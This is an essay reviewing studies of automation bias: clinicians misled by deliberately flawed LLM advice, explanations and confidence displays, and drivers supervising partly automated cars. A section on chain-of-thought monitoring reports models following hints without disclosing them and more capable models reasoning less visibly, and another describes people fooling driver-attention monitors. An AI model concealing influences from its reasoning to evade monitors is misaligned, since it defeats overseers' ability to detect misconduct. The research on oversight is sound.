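Most employers give their staff a more general course on how AI works and where it goes wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians from several institutions in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

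Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the usual reference sources and advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians, chosen at random, got the model's advice unaltered. For the others, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know which advice a physician had received graded the physician's reasoning, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

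Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted gap in how often their first-choice diagnosis was right was larger, at 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). These averages understate the loss in the three cases with errors, which would be about 28 points per case if the whole 14-point loss came from them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some of those in the flawed-advice group may never have seen an error.

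The model's age matters little because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The high error rate is a bigger difference from practice, since half the cases contained an error. Current models make far fewer errors, so they would mislead physicians less often, but the research on rare targets suggests that physicians would also catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to bad advice. It cannot show whether the training helped, because all the participants had taken it. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* cannot show whether training helped either, because all 60 participants in that trial had trained in AI.

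To measure the effect of a course, researchers would have to assign some people to take it and others not to, then count how many AI errors each group caught. A questionnaire about AI is a poor substitute for that count. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did a role-playing exercise about how language models learn scored higher on a scale of AI literacy than a control group (55.2 against 51.4), with the biggest gain in knowledge about data. The groups did not differ significantly in their scores for detecting AI or for recognising its attempts to persuade. The study was about persuasion and did not count the factual errors people caught, but it suggests that people can learn more about AI without becoming much better at noticing when it is trying to persuade them.

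The Berlin experiments suggest adding cases to such a course in which physicians work with an AI that sometimes gives wrong advice and find out immediately afterwards which errors they accepted. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a similar pilot for second-year medical students, which combined a lecture on what AI can and cannot do with a chatbot exercise. To test whether the exercise adds anything, a trial would need a group that attended only the lecture, and a second test some months later. Employers who train staff to satisfy European rules on oversight could run this comparison at little extra cost by giving the exercise to half their staff first.

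### Pointing to the suspicious case

A course can only teach people that some answers will be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi's group tried to show physicians which answers to doubt. The 72 participants, all trained in AI, diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

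Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so its results don't show which of them helped. The traffic light seems more likely, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case and didn't indicate where the errors were.

Errors inserted by researchers may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. Models from different companies can share the same gap in knowledge, so all three might approve a wrong answer and the light would stay green. A physician would then have less reason to check the answer closely than if there were no light, which is Bainbridge's problem of who notices when the alarm fails.

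## Explanations given to doctors and other users of AI advice

The traffic light in Qazi's second trial showed physicians which answers to doubt but not what was wrong with them, so it was a form of transparency rather than an explanation. A program that reads chest X-rays would provide transparency by reporting that it is 62% sure of pneumonia, and an explanation by highlighting the patch of lung that led to the diagnosis.

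An explanation should lead people to accept more of the AI's right advice and less of its wrong advice. If it leads them to accept more of both, their results will still improve as long as the AI is usually right, but they will catch fewer of its errors. Researchers therefore have to test right and wrong advice separately, and some do not. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants received only correct advice, so anything that made them more trusting would have looked like a benefit.

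### Hospital clinicians and a biased AI

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested both kinds of advice in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. In an online survey, they read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at each patient's chest X-ray and test results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI advice, with an accuracy of 73.0%. For six more patients, they also saw an AI model's rating of each diagnosis. The ratings came from a standard model for three of these patients, and from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased for the other three.

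About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model relied on. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or over. The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in these patients.

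The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| AI model | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who had heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those without them, but the interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may have had no effect or undone more than half of the harm. Even at the top of that range, the biased advice would still have lowered clinicians' scores by about four points.

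Biased advice also lowered accuracy much more than standard advice raised it. If clinicians always reacted as they did in this study when they saw no heatmaps, the AI would lower their overall accuracy once its advice was biased in more than about one case in five (2.9 ÷ 14.2).

According to The Hospitalist, most of the harm came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient did not have. Jabbour told the magazine that the team had meant the heatmaps to make the problem obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that the model was "completely focused" on areas unrelated to the illness. Mistakes in real systems are likely to be subtler.

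The researchers acknowledge that an online survey differs from a hospital ward, and that their participants were younger than average. They tested clinicians who decide on treatment, and others, such as radiologists, might have understood the heatmaps better. But general hospital staff would use such a tool too, so their difficulty still matters.

Smaller studies of doctors have also found little added benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw highlights. The gain from the highlights was small enough to be due to chance.

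In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced their choices, but adding a simple explanation of which patient data mattered most did not increase that influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were were unrelated to how much the explanations changed their prescriptions. Hospitals therefore can't determine how an explanation affects prescribing by asking doctors whether they like it.

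### Why an explanation can make wrong advice more convincing

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had seemed to help. In all of them, the AI alone did better than people with its help. In one, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In such studies, people do better the more often they agree with the AI, so an explanation can raise their scores just by persuading them to agree. The results are therefore weak evidence that explanations help people catch the AI's errors.

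Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the entrance test for US law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, while others also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI for the reviews, and was a short written argument for the logic questions. Each condition had about 100 participants, who earned a bonus for high accuracy.

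On the beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw explanations. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, leaving little net change.

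This is easy to understand for the logic questions. The researchers wrote a supporting argument for every possible answer, with the same tone and length, so when the AI chose wrongly, people read a competent argument for the wrong answer. An explanation helps readers catch a mistake only if they can see a flaw in it, and readers who could easily see the flaw might not have needed the AI.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, explanations of its chosen answer improved accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. People working alone correctly judged most of the reviews that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants, who learned after each review whether they had been correct, noticed these clear mistakes and began to rely on the AI less. This fits the Berlin experiments, in which people checked more after experiencing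 the machine's failures.

Better explanations did not solve the problem. One of the researchers picked out convincing phrases by hand to use as explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw these explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. But the people who saw the explanations were not significantly more accurate.

The team also tried adding the case for the AI's second choice whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with its uncertain answers, but they still had to work out which answer was right, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

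### When checking is easier than doing the task

Explanations can reduce overreliance under some conditions. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer unchecked. An explanation should therefore help when it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

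They tested this with mazes. Participants had to find the true exit out of four, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the path to it highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so participants could find the mistake by tracing the path. In a large maze, this is much faster than finding a path themselves.

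The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but made no clear difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide. People could easily solve the smallest mazes without help, so the path saved them little effort.

Other participants received the same path as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"). They accepted wrong exits about as often as people given no explanation, even in the hardest mazes. The list contained everything needed to find the error, but following it took a lot of effort. In an exploratory test with 15 people, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit.

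People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This suggests that overreliance is partly a choice about how much effort to make, which employers can influence through the time and rewards they give for checking. Cognitive forcing also changes that choice, by making it harder to accept an answer without thinking.

The maze task is unusually favourable to explanations because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, and the researchers made sure that every wrong exit came with a visibly broken path. A heatmap does not prove a diagnosis. At best, it can show that the AI relied on the wrong part of the image, and the doctor must then make the diagnosis without the AI. This may be one reason Jabbour's heatmaps helped so little, though her study did not measure how much effort clinicians spent checking.

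### Chatbot answers with explanations and sources

Like the highlighted path, a link to a reliable source can make a chatbot's factual answer easier to check, because reading the relevant passage is often quicker than researching the question from scratch. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared sources with explanations. In the experiment, 308 US adults answered difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw answers presented as a fictional chatbot's, which the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity. Half of these answers were wrong.

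Some answers came with a paragraph of supporting detail, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people's final answers were correct.

| What came with the chatbot's answer | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

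The explanation made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of their benefit when the chatbot was wrong. Even in the best condition, people accepted 68% of the wrong answers. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so this share would probably be lower on ordinary questions.

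The design that best helps people catch errors may not give the highest overall accuracy. If people reacted in the same way to a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would answer about 74% of questions correctly with explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone. Someone who accepted every answer would score 90%. For trivia, an employer might reasonably prefer the more persuasive design, or no checking at all. For drug doses, one missed error may do far more harm than several needless checks, so the design that exposes more errors may be better despite its lower overall accuracy.

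Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked were correct 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click and 19.5% for those who had no links. People chose whether to click, so those who clicked may have been more careful and done better anyway. In an earlier study of 16 people who thought aloud while a researcher watched, the click rate was 64%, compared with 26% in the main experiment. Tests of oversight in which people know someone is watching may therefore overestimate how much they check at work.

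Kim and colleagues used only real, relevant links that were mostly accurate. They warn that broken or irrelevant links could make matters worse, because even an unopened link makes an answer seem more credible. They suggest placing sources above the explanation or highlighting them. Linking to the exact passage should also help, by the reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues, because people may not be willing to take the time to find one sentence in a fifty-page document.

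Contradictions within an explanation also make people more wary of the answer. In one explanation, the chatbot said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. When a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, 30.3% of people's final answers were correct, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. However, only three explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not added them deliberately, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. As models improve, their explanations will probably contain fewer contradictions, which would make the remaining errors harder for users to notice.

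### Long answers and displays of confidence

A longer explanation can also make an answer more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people how likely each answer from three language models was to be right. People were more confident in answers with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in answers with short ones (24 to 34 words). The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

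The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people did when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Steyvers and colleagues calculated this confidence from the probabilities each model assigned to possible answers. They then measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people scored about 0.6. The models are now old, but the result shows that fluent text can leave out uncertainty that a system could have reported.

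The simplest way to report a model's confidence levels is in words. The researchers had the models begin some answers with phrases such as "I am not sure", then analysed only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became more accurate, and they distinguished right from wrong answers better. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most participants did not know enough about the subject. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments replaced a model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

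A warning therefore helps only people who have some other way of reaching the right answer. The signals in Qazi's trial may have improved diagnoses because the physicians could work through a suspicious case themselves. A user who lacks the knowledge to do this needs a colleague or a reliable reference to consult when the AI's answer is uncertain.

A confidence display must also be calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the AI is right. Suppose a hospital lets doctors skip checking any result for which the AI reports 95% confidence. If the AI is well calibrated, about 50 of every 1,000 such results will be wrong. If it is right only 85% of the time on these results, doctors will let about 150 errors through unchecked.

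*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that commercially available models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Showing users the models' stated confidence would therefore mislead them most on hard cases, where they most need a warning. Developers can partly correct this. Bansal and colleagues used reviews with known answers to adjust their review-reading model's poorly calibrated confidence scores before showing them to participants. An employer would have to check the calibration again on its own cases, and after each update.

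A confidence display helps users decide which cases to check only if it generally shows lower confidence for wrong answers than for right ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. An AI that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but users can't use that number to decide which cases to check. Even a display that meets this requirement will show high confidence for some errors, and it will make those harder to catch.

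In Bansal's experiment, explanations added no significant benefit once people could see the AI's confidence. This result is sometimes used to argue for showing confidence instead of explanations. But everyone who had the AI's help also saw its confidence, so the experiment cannot separate the improvement due to seeing its confidence from the improvement due to its answers.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

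None of this shows whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the AI actually reached its answer. Chatbots mostly give reasons for thinking an answer is correct, which may have little to do with how they arrived at it. In a think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's explanations were at least somewhat faithful, especially when it listed steps or cited sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models disagreed.

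How much this matters depends on what the user is checking. In the maze, it makes no difference how the AI found the path, because anyone can verify the path. The same is true of a mathematical proof or a quotation from a contract. But someone who wants to know whether a model bases its diagnoses on patients' age needs a faithful account of how it reached them. A model can give sound medical reasons for a diagnosis it based on age, and those reasons would hide the bias.

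Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. It can leave things out, even though it might seem more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes what influenced an answer from the steps the model took to reach it. For example, a chain of thought could correctly show how the model calculated a drug dose but omit that a remark in the user's question had influenced the choice of drug.

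Experiments with hints have tested whether a model's chain of thought omits things that influenced its answer. Dhoot, in *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, reports that eleven models readily followed simple hints, even incorrect ones. When a hint took real computation to use, the models had to write that computation out. A simple influence, such as a user's stated opinion, may therefore not appear in the text. If a chain of thought doesn't mention an influence, that is only weak evidence that the influence played no part.

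This problem may grow as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studied how well models reason without writing anything down. Models were better at this when their base model, the version first trained on large amounts of text, was better at predicting text. Some changes to the models' design also improved this ability. Later training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, could increase a model's control over what its chain of thought reveals.

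Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect measures of how far people can monitor a model through its reasoning. They conclude that the results together indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that some safety researchers already see this in OpenAI's Astra, which they say reasons less in visible text. A user should therefore not take a short or tidy chain of thought as a sign that the model had little else to consider.

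### The case for explanations in audits, debugging and care

Defenders of explanations can point out that most of these experiments tested only one use of them, which is helping a person decide whether to accept a single answer. Bansal and colleagues list others, including finding faults in a model, teaching people a task and meeting legal requirements. A developer looking for faults has more time than a doctor with a patient waiting, and can compare many cases.

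A clinician who sees one odd heatmap from Jabbour's biased model may dismiss it, but an auditor who looks through several hundred may notice that the model keeps highlighting bones instead of lungs. The hospital could then reject the model, and no clinician would have to catch its errors one at a time. The benefit of studying explanations is also more likely to justify the effort in an audit, because one discovery protects every later patient. Jabbour called for researchers to identify biased behaviour before hospitals use a model.

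Explanations can also mislead auditors. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust faulty models too much when deciding whether to deploy them. To test whether explanations help auditors, researchers could plant a known bias in some models and compare how many biased models auditors find with and without explanations. They would also have to count how many sound models the auditors reject.

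The case is stronger for monitoring a model's chain of thought for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that this can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations accept that it will miss some misbehaviour and recommend using it alongside other safety methods. Monitoring can be useful even if a model's written reasoning is not always faithful, because a stated intention to cheat is important evidence, although the absence of one does not prove the model honest. Monitoring becomes less useful as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

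*Designing AI tools to advance health equity* argues that explanations matter especially in poorer countries, where doctors often cannot order another test or ask a specialist. It describes tools that assess a patient's risk of a blood clot in the lung and show which risk factors counted most, which helps doctors interpret the result and explain it to the patient. It also reports that clinicians accept AI results more readily when they can understand them. But greater acceptance helps patients only when the result is right, and a doctor who cannot order another test is unlikely to discover that a convincing explanation was wrong.

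## Drivers who supervise partly automated cars

A driver whose car is heading for an obstacle has only seconds, too little time to study an explanation or open a source as a doctor can. Carmakers therefore rely mainly on monitoring drivers and warning them when their attention seems to lapse. This is the largest-scale use of enforced attention so far. Partial automation was available on more than half of new models in 2023, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, or IIHS (2024), a US non-profit funded by car insurers.

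### How a car checks its driver

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows down behind other traffic, with lane centring, which steers the car towards the middle of its lane. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise are examples. The car does most of the driving on a motorway, but it may fail to react to an obstacle or a faded lane marking. The driver has to watch the road the whole time and take over when the system fails, often without warning. Bainbridge thought automation prepared people worst for these two jobs, monitoring and taking over.

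*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) points out that no car on the market can detect what its driver is thinking, so attention has to be inferred from behaviour. Some steering wheels contain a torque sensor, which measures turning force. It may miss a hand resting still, and a driver can trigger it with a knee. Other wheels detect touch, and some cars have a camera that follows the driver's head or eyes. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla drivers complained of being told to hold the wheel when they were already holding it. AgriNews (2023) reports that other drivers found the wheel check easy to fool.

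For IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), engineers tried to defeat the driver-attention checks in 14 systems. They covered the camera, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. In cars that allow hands-free driving, they also held a foam block the size of a phone. Under the ratings, a car should give two kinds of warning within 10 seconds, add a third or begin an emergency slowdown within 20, and in any case start slowing within 35. One Lexus system gave its first warnings after 4 seconds and began slowing after 16, but seven other systems had not given two kinds of warning after 15 seconds. The engineers rated one system acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor.

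A poor overall rating did not always mean poor monitoring. In IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, both Ford systems scored acceptable on monitoring and good on reminders, but were rated poor overall, having scored poor in a category that covers seat belts and automatic emergency braking. The engineers tested how cars react to deliberate misuse, not how well ordinary drivers cope when the automation fails.

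### Eyes on the road and still a crash

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied such failures on a test track in Sweden. Their 106 drivers, all Volvo employees, spent half an hour following another car at up to 70 km/h while software drove almost perfectly. The car in front then swerved, revealing a stationary inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane about three seconds ahead. Drivers could also see the object earlier, from a bend 14 seconds before they reached it.

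The first 30 drivers had only a general instruction to supervise, and their car gave no reminders. Eleven of them looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself for these 30 drivers but not for the other 76, who had fuller instructions and got a warning if they looked away for too long. Some also got a warning if they let go of the wheel.

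| Instructions | Reminders about | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Half-hour class | Eyes | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Half-hour class | Eyes and hands | 30 | 9 (30%) |

The reminders improved attention. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers with reminders looked at the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% for the first group. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle, although the class had covered the car's inability to detect objects on the road. Seven of the nine who crashed in the last group had their hands on the wheel beforehand. The differences in crashes between the three groups are small enough to be due to chance.

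Most of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle or had realised too late that it would not. They rated their trust in it at an average of 6.2 out of 7, against 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. They gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have been justifying what they had done. But the interviews suggest that situation awareness often failed at its third level, prediction. These drivers had the obstacle in view but were wrong about what the car would do. An eye-tracking camera cannot detect that mistake, because a driver can look at the road without being ready to act.

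Inattention still played a part. Among drivers who had taken the class, 6 of the 16 who crashed glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who did not crash. Stricter monitoring might have prevented some of those six crashes. It would not have helped the five drivers who crashed after reading only the manual, since all of them looked at the road throughout those five seconds. An earlier failure had not put the manual-only group on guard either. Fifteen minutes before the bag appeared, their car had drifted into the next lane, and six of the group's sixteen drivers had done nothing about it. In the Berlin experiments, too, experience of one kind of failure did not prepare people for another.

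The 28% is not an estimate for public roads. No group drove by hand, so we do not know how many would have hit the obstacle without automation. The drivers knew they were in a test, and some said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. But real drivers may go for months without needing to step in, and people are worse at catching rare targets. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* reports that investigators of real crashes have also named overreliance as a contributing factor. The simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* concluded that drivers are generally unsuitable as monitors if they must recognise a malfunction by themselves.

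### How drivers adapted to Tesla's warnings

A half-hour track test is too short to show what happens once the warnings become familiar. Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people who had never used partial automation through a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At the time, Autopilot checked only for turning force on the wheel. If it detected none, it showed an icon, a message and a flashing blue light, then added sounds. Finally, it slowed the car and could not be used again for the rest of the trip.

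The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They already had a hand on the wheel for roughly half of the warnings. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first-stage warnings rose by 26%, while the rate of warnings that escalated fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. By the fourth week, they also spent more of the time around a first-stage warning with both hands off the wheel (up 33 percentage points) and their eyes off the road (up 9 points). Once a warning ended, they let go of the wheel about a second sooner than in the first week.

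First-stage warnings drew drivers' attention away from the road because the message appeared on the central screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a warning and 56% of the time during it.

IIHS president David Harkey says in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that if you train people to think paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, "that's exactly what they'll do." In a parallel study, 29 people driving a Volvo S90 ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the automation on than off. One group was distracted for more than 30% of the time they had the automation on.

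Fourteen drivers are too few to give reliable rates for all Tesla owners, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 times that Autopilot locked a driver out. The researchers also coded behaviour only around the warnings, so they could not tell how attentive drivers were the rest of the time. If a camera monitored attention, nudging the wheel would not be enough, although drivers could learn the camera's timing too. The fall in escalated warnings shows that people change their behaviour when ignoring a warning has consequences, but these drivers mainly learned to respond to the warning in time.

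### The Tesla recall and the rules in Europe

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked on highways. Quartz reports that the agency analysed 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) mentions at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, conceding that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

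Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update. The update made the warnings larger, moved them closer to the driver's line of sight in two models, and suspended Autopilot for a week for repeatedly inattentive drivers, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Teslarati reports that it also added further checks on drivers who used the steering function away from controlled-access highways or when approaching traffic controls.

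In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation. It had found that Autopilot's controls and warnings were in some circumstances insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. On the same day it opened an inquiry into whether the update had solved the problem. It knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, but nobody had compared that number with how many to expect without the update, so the number alone isn't enough to judge whether the update worked. The regulator's own tests give more reason to doubt that it did. When testers covered the cabin camera, the warnings began at the same point in updated and older software, according to PropertyCasualty360. Tesla had also said that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. Drivers inclined to misuse Autopilot are probably the least likely to opt in.

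By the end of January 2026, almost 99% of the recalled cars had the update (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) gives 2,007,492). That figure does not show whether drivers paid attention. The inquiry still appears to be open, more than two years after it began. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, the highest monthly total so far. Four of the crashes were fatal. The record total does not prove that the remedy failed, because wider use of the systems would also raise it. Tesla could have tested the remedy properly by sending the update to a random half of the cars a few weeks early, then comparing how often drivers in each half looked away.

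European countries set requirements in advance. United Nations Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, requires partly automated cars to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to give escalating warnings if not. The countries that apply it include those of the European Union. Since July 2026 the EU has also required all new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers, even when they are steering by hand. The United States has no equivalent standard for driver monitoring, so NHTSA has to act through recalls. A car could meet both European requirements even if its driver wrongly expected it to brake for an obstacle such as a rubbish bag.

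### The manufacturers' case and the crash data

Manufacturers argue that automation and an attentive driver are safer together than a driver alone, and say that they tell drivers to stay attentive. Tesla tells owners that the car cannot drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times (Associated Press, 2024). It also reports that its cars travel several times as far between crashes on Autopilot as the average American car does. But people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes per mile are less common anyway, and Teslas are newer than the average car. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the difference is due to automation.

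Comparing cars of the same model with and without partial automation is fairer. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) did this for Nissan Rogues and BMWs, using police records from 17 US states. Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had a front-to-rear crash rate 49% lower than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. For Rogues that also had partial automation, the rate was 62% lower.

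The extra reduction may not support the manufacturers, because it was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to switch the automation on. The Rogues with partial automation were also more likely to have decent headlights, and the differences in crashes were greatest in the dark. Among the BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on crashes in which a car leaves its lane, the kind Cicchino could examine. Insurance claims for the two makes also fell with emergency braking but did not fall significantly further with partial automation.

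IIHS concludes that partial automation is a convenience, like heated seats. But the police records and claims do not show whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and the cars date from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. The data also do not show that partial automation makes driving more dangerous. Adaptive cruise control is associated with longer following distances and less tailgating, which might roughly offset the harm from distraction.

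The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much clearer. With this system, the person drives throughout and the computer brakes only when a collision is near, whereas under partial automation the computer drives and the person is the emergency backup.

Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either stop relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. Some companies have removed the driver. IIHS reports that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. NHTSA opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified that the cars met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

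Carmakers that rely on a driver to supervise the car can give that driver more to do. IIHS awards points when the driver has to start or confirm every lane change, and when lane centring stays on while the driver steers. In the 2024 tests, Super Cruise and both Tesla systems switched lane centring off as soon as the driver steered, which can discourage people from taking part in the driving. A car could also hand control back to the driver at intervals.

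## Deciding before the AI answers, and taking turns with it

A driver who is warned to watch the road still has little to do. Designers can also hold people's attention by leaving them part of the task. The person and the machine can take turns or do different steps. When an AI gives advice, the person can also answer before seeing its recommendation.

### Handing the task back for ten minutes

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested turn-taking in a flight simulation. Participants did tracking and fuel-management tasks by hand while watching for failures in an automated engine task. For the first 40 minutes, every group detected failures poorly. Some participants then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and they detected significantly more failures once it was automated again. In another group, the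 computer handed over the task only to people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard, and this also improved detection.

The second arrangement spares people who are coping well, but an employer would need to know who they are. The researchers knew because they had created the failures themselves, whereas an employer would probably have to plant errors to find out. The three sessions lasted 90 minutes in all, so the researchers followed people for only about 40 minutes after their turn. That is too short to show how often people would need a turn in a job that lasts years.

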